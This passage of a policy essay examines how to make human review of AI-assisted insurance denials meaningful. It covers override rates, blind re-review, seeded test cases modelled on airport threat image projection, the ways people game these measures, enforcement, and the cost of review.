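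Fear can keep staff from overriding an algorithm even when the system lets them. When Poland's public employment offices introduced a profiling algorithm, staff received a handbook explaining that the system recorded every change they made. According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, staff rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment for errors.

Most tests of human review need a log. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, advises organisations to record overrides and the reviewer's reasons for them. But a log that records only disagreements singles out the reviewers who disagree as troublemakers. Organisations should therefore log every decision and ask for reasons of the same length whether the reviewer upholds or reverses the AI's assessment. Reviewers should still answer for careless work, as the Dutch draft accepts, but they should be as accountable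 for upholding a wrong denial as for reversing a correct one.

Independence also depends on who assigns the cases. A manager who chooses the reviewer for appeals like Mrs Dunn's can send the expensive ones to the strictest doctor, so a computer should assign cases at random among qualified reviewers. External reviewers face similar but weaker pressure if the insurer picks their firm and can replace it the next year. A regulator can remove that pressure by assigning the cases itself.

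No way of paying reviewers is fully neutral. A share of the savings, as in the WISeR pilot, rewards refusals. A flat fee per case gives reviewers no stake in the result but rewards speed, and hourly pay rewards slowness. A salary with no volume bonus seems the least bad choice. Instructions can also bias reviewers. One of the Dutch authority's examples is an intermediary that tells reviewers not to decide in policyholders' favour too often. Audits should therefore cover training material and internal messages as well as pay records.

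No single review time suits every case, because cases differ so much. The Dutch authority suggests timing several trial runs with reviewers, using made-up data if necessary. A reviewer who has twenty minutes for a 300-page file can spend four seconds on each page, which is enough only if the file has an index.

Mello and colleagues propose a further rule for the check before a denial. Insurers would have to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a medical professional assesses complex ones without an AI tool first summarising the file and recommending a denial. The researchers accept that this saves less time. A regulator would need the software's logs to check whether insurers' attestations were true.

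Not every decision needs all these safeguards. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, wrote in a checklist for those institutions that oversight should be proportionate to the risk, with more formal and fail-safe processes where the risk is high (EDPS, 2026). A duplicate bill for $40 needs only a quick look and an occasional audit, but a decision to end someone's rehabilitation needs closer review.

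### What each test can show

An organisation can follow all seven rules and still have reviewers who miss most errors, as doctors did in several experiments. It therefore has to test the results too.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | That nobody could have read the file | That somebody did read it |
| Override rate | A sudden change, or a rate close to zero | Whether the overrides were right |
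| Differences between reviewers | That the result depends on who reads the file | Which reviewer is right |
| Reversals at the next level | Errors that an outsider found | Errors in cases that went no further |
| Seeded cases | Whether reviewers catch a known error | How many errors real cases contain |
| Blind re-review of a random sample | How many errors reviewers missed | Errors that the file itself conceals |
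| Results by patient group | Who is getting worse results | Why |

When a computer assigns cases at random, large differences between reviewers' reversal rates show that outcomes depend on the reviewer. Suppose that over many cases one doctor reverses 2% of denials and her colleague reverses 20%. Their caseloads are alike, so at least 18 in every 100 claimants would get a different answer depending on which doctor reviewed the file. But matching rates don't prove that the reviews are sound, because reviewers who uphold every denial also have matching rates.

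The override rate is the easiest figure to collect but probably also the easiest to misread. If software is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer overrides exactly those 100. A reviewer who overrides 100 cases at random has the same 10% rate but corrects only about ten errors and reverses about 90 sound decisions. If the software were wrong only 1% of the time, a perfect reviewer would have a rate of 1%.

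The right override rate equals the software's error rate in the cases under review, and nobody knows that error rate. The override rate should fall as the software improves, and it should usually be higher on appeal than in a pre-decision check. The Dutch authority treats the figure as a starting point for investigation. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, similarly treat repeated override patterns as a warning that should prompt a review of the system. A fall from 8% to 1% in the month after managers set a new savings target would warrant investigation, whatever the ideal rate is.

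### A worked audit

Suppose an insurer's reviewers read 1,000 denials, of which 100 are wrong. They reverse 12, and 10 of those 12 were wrong.

| | Wrong denials | Correct denials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Upheld | 90 | 898 | 988 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The reviewers caught 10% of the errors. They still decided 908 cases correctly, or 90.8%, but they would have got 90% right by upholding every denial without reading it.

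The insurer can't see this table. It knows only that reviewers reversed 12 denials and upheld 988, so it has to estimate how many of the upheld denials are wrong. It gives a random sample of 200 of them to new reviewers who do not know the earlier result. Since 90 of the 988 upheld denials (about 9.1%) are wrong, the new reviewers should find about 18 wrong denials in the sample.

At a rate of 18 errors in 200 cases, all 988 would contain about 89 errors. The new reviewers also reread the 12 reversals and agree with 10 of them. The insurer can therefore estimate that its original reviewers caught 10 of about 99 errors, or about 10%.

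The estimated catch rate would vary by chance from sample to sample. In about 95% of samples, these reviewers would find between 11 and 25 errors, giving an estimated catch rate of roughly 7% to 16%. Even at the top of that range, they would be missing more than four-fifths of the errors.

The new reviewers' own mistakes are a bigger worry. If they caught every wrong denial in the sample but also faulted 5% of the 182 correct ones, they would report 27 errors instead of 18. Two people should read each file separately, with a third to settle disagreements. The insurer should mix the 12 reversals in with the 200 upheld cases and remove the earlier decisions from all of them, because knowing those decisions may sway the new reviewers towards the same answer.

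They should also work from the evidence that was available at the time, because a scan from the following month would make a reasonable decision look careless. But rereading the file can't reveal what nobody wrote down. If the facility never recorded Mrs Dunn's fall, every reader will agree that she was doing well. Phoning the claimants in a small part of the sample would give some idea of how often that happens.

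A sample of 200 is also too small for comparing groups of patients. If one in ten upheld cases involves someone who speaks little English, the sample will contain about 20 such cases and perhaps two errors, too few to support a conclusion. The insurer would have to draw extra cases from that group. It should compare missed errors as well as reversal rates, since a low reversal rate could mean that the group's denials were sound or that its members had no help explaining what was wrong.

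### Seeded cases and the airport evidence

A seeded case is a test case with a known error, placed among the real ones. Airports have used seeded cases for decades under the name threat image projection. Software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. When officers see something suspicious, they press a button and immediately learn whether the software added it. European Union rules require more training for officers whose detection rate falls below a set level.

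The method is meant to measure how well officers search and to make threats less rare, because people are worse at finding things they almost never see. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which drew on millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport screening, found that players detected extremely rare items very poorly. Someone who checks denials from accurate software is in a similar position. If only one denial in 200 is wrong, she may go days without seeing an error and stop expecting one. Rarity should matter less on appeal, where errors are probably more common.

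The best evidence on measurement comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed about 1.2 million seeded images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years, and compared the officers' scores with results from 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through. Officers found the item in 79% of the covert tests. Officers who scored one standard deviation above average on seeded images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, after adjusting for factors such as the test's difficulty.

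The scores therefore give some indication of how well officers search in practice. But officers did better on seeded images than in the covert tests, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that an officer would find 90% of real threats. Buser and colleagues also describe an earlier study that found a link between the two measures in one set of data but not in another.

It is less certain that seeding makes people better at finding real threats. *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?* states that it does, and proposes slipping fictional patients into radiologists' work for the same purpose. Buser and colleagues did not test whether seeding improves detection of real threats. Detection of seeded images rose at their airport over the four years, but the officers may have just learned to recognize the images.

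Buser and colleagues also cite research in which officers thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that artificial-looking images may undermine the method. Some officers may also relax too early, assuming a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fictional threat.

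An insurer could build seeded appeals from old cases that an external reviewer has settled. Staff would change the names and dates, restore the original denial and put the file in the queue. A case in which the decisive fact is a single line in the nursing notes would test whether the reviewer reads them. Some seeded files should contain correct denials, because otherwise a reviewer who reverses everything would get a perfect score. (Most airports can't measure false alarms this way, since they add threats to real bags. Those that insert complete images of fictional bags can include harmless ones.)

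Buser and colleagues found that about 100 seeded images per officer gave a score reliable enough for a first indication, as long as the images were hard enough. Decisions with consequences for the officer, such as compulsory retraining, needed more than 200 on average. An appeal reviewer who works 1,800 hours a year, with 3% of her cases seeded, would see 162 seeded files a year at 20 minutes a case and reach 100 in about seven months. At an hour a case, she would need almost two years. The airport thresholds may not carry over to medical files, but they suggest that seeded cases will often give a more reliable measure of a whole department than of one doctor.

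The Dutch data protection authority and the ICO both suggest "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately feeds reviewers misleading information to see whether they object. The Dutch authority also suggests giving reviewers some cases with no algorithmic answer. No published study seems to have tested either practice on people who decide health appeals.

### How to game the measures

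Once a measure affects someone's bonus or a company's licence, people will look for the cheapest way to improve it.

| Measure | Cheapest way to game it | Measure that exposes this |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Leave the file open on the screen and do something else | Seeded cases |
| Override rate | Reverse a few cheap denials, or grant one extra day | Blind re-review, with the value of the care granted |
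| Differences between reviewers | Tell everyone to follow the same line | Blind re-review by outsiders |
| Reversals at the next level | Make it hard to go further | The share of upheld cases that reach the next level |
| Seeded cases | Learn to recognise them and warn colleagues | Blind re-review of real cases |
| Blind re-review | Choose an easy sample or friendly re-reviewers | Reversals by an external body |
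| Results by patient group | Leave the patient's group blank | The share of records with no entry |

Reviewers can easily meet an override target with token reversals. Suppose a regulator told the insurer in the worked example to raise its override rate from 1.2% to 5%. The reviewers could comply by reversing 38 of the other 988 denials at random. They would correct three or four of the 90 remaining errors, and the catch rate would rise from 10% to about 13%. If they picked the 38 smallest bills instead, the insurer would hardly notice the cost. Partial reversals make this easier still, because granting Mrs Dunn one of the ten days she asked for would count as a reversal in American figures.

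Written reasons can also be faked, since software can now write a fluent paragraph about any file. One check is to remove the names from a few decisions and ask someone to match each to its appeal letter. This catches boilerplate decisions, but not a tailored paragraph that the reviewer never thought about. For those, the insurer again needs to know whether the decision was right.

Seeded cases and blind re-review are the strongest pair of checks because they have different weaknesses. Seeded cases have known answers but may look artificial, while re-review uses real cases whose answers experts may dispute. If a department finds 90% of seeded errors but only 10% of real ones, its reviewers have probably learned to recognize the seeded cases. Time records are a useful third measure, mainly because they are cheap to collect and can immediately show that a reviewer had too little time to review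 a case.

Mello and colleagues point out that some models learn from which outputs their users accept, so errors that staff fail to correct can make the software worse. They describe a related problem with programs that predict which appeals will succeed. If such a program learns from the decisions of an insurer that upholds nearly all its denials, it will predict that few appeals will succeed, and the insurer can take this as a reason to keep denying them.

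### Who enforces the conditions

The law firm DLA Piper observes that a governance document may place a person "in the loop" while the actual workflow gives that person little time or information. Someone outside the organisation therefore needs a way to discover this and make the organisation change it.

Publishing figures is the cheapest method. *AI's New Role in Prior Authorizations*, an industry opinion article from Insurance Thought Leadership, predicts that the rates American insurers must now publish will make persistently high denials a financial and reputational liability, but it offers no evidence that this has happened. The published rates are also a poor measure of missed errors, for the same reasons that reversal rates are a poor measure of accuracy. A catch rate from a blind re-review would be far more useful to a patient choosing a plan. Mello and colleagues want regulators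 to require insurers to disclose which AI tools they used, how they applied them and what results the tools produced.

An audit goes further because the regulator can draw the sample and read the files. The inspector general's 2022 study showed that this is feasible and uncovered errors in denials that nobody had appealed. Mello and colleagues note that federal rules set some standards for AI in Medicare Advantage prior authorization but do not require plans to have a process for ensuring compliance. Audits are expensive and infrequent, so it matters who can request one. Liu and Liu propose giving each clinical AI system a predefined review trigger that a named person or body outside the team running it can invoke. For an insurer, that body could be a patients' organisation that has seen the same complaint 20 times. They note that the proposal still needs evaluation.

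Penalties for high reversal rates are riskier. If the penalty covers internal appeals, the insurer can avoid it by upholding every denial, so the rule would produce the rubber-stamping it was meant to prevent. Penalising a high appeal rate, as CMS has said it will do in WISeR, gives companies a reason to make better decisions but also to make appealing harder. It seems safer to penalise only reversals by an external reviewer, and only where upheld denials go to that reviewer automatically. An insurer can then avoid the penalty by getting the first decision right or by granting the appeal, both of which help the patient.

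Liability makes the organisation pay for the harm it caused, which suits cases where the harm was large. Lawsuits are slow, though, as the families suing over nH Predict have found. Liability should also fall on the organisation, because a doctor who could lose her house over one wrong reversal would have good reason never to reverse an assessment. The Dutch authority likewise warns against leaving responsibility with the individual reviewer.

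There is little evidence that any of these methods makes reviewers more careful. Automatic outside review may help explain the high reversal rates in Medicare Advantage, but a plan can concede an appeal without reading the file properly. CMS's corrective order against Virtix concerned late answers. The clearest example of monitoring that changed what reviewers did comes from Poland, where it made them agree with the algorithm.

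### What a 20-minute review would cost

Reviewing 1,000 appeals for 20 minutes each takes 333 hours. If we assume a doctor's time costs $150 an hour including overheads, the reviews cost $50,000. Re-reviewing 200 of the cases at the same pace adds $10,000, and 30 seeded cases add $1,500. The total is $61,500, or about $62 an appeal. With nurses at an assumed $60 an hour, it would be $24,600. A 20-minute conversation with every claimant would add another $50,000 at the doctor's rate. None of these figures includes collecting the records, settling disagreements between re-reviewers or writing the seeded cases.

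Whether this is good value depends on how many more errors the reviewers catch. If they caught 50 of the 100 errors in the worked example instead of 10, the insurer would spend about $1,540 for each extra patient who got the right answer. If they caught only 20, it would spend $6,150. For comparison, Mrs Dunn's ten days would cost $5,000, at $500 a day. Nobody has measured which catch rate is more realistic, but an insurer could find out by running the audit before and after the change.

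The $62 version would have cost roughly $29 million for all the Medicare Advantage appeals in 2024. Having a doctor spend 20 minutes on every denial before it went out would have cost about $205 million.

For very small claims, the cost of review takes up a larger share of the savings from a denial. A $50 review would use up more than a third of what Cigna expected to save on each nerve test that PxDx denied. If an insurer finds a proper review too expensive for such a claim, it can pay the claim instead.
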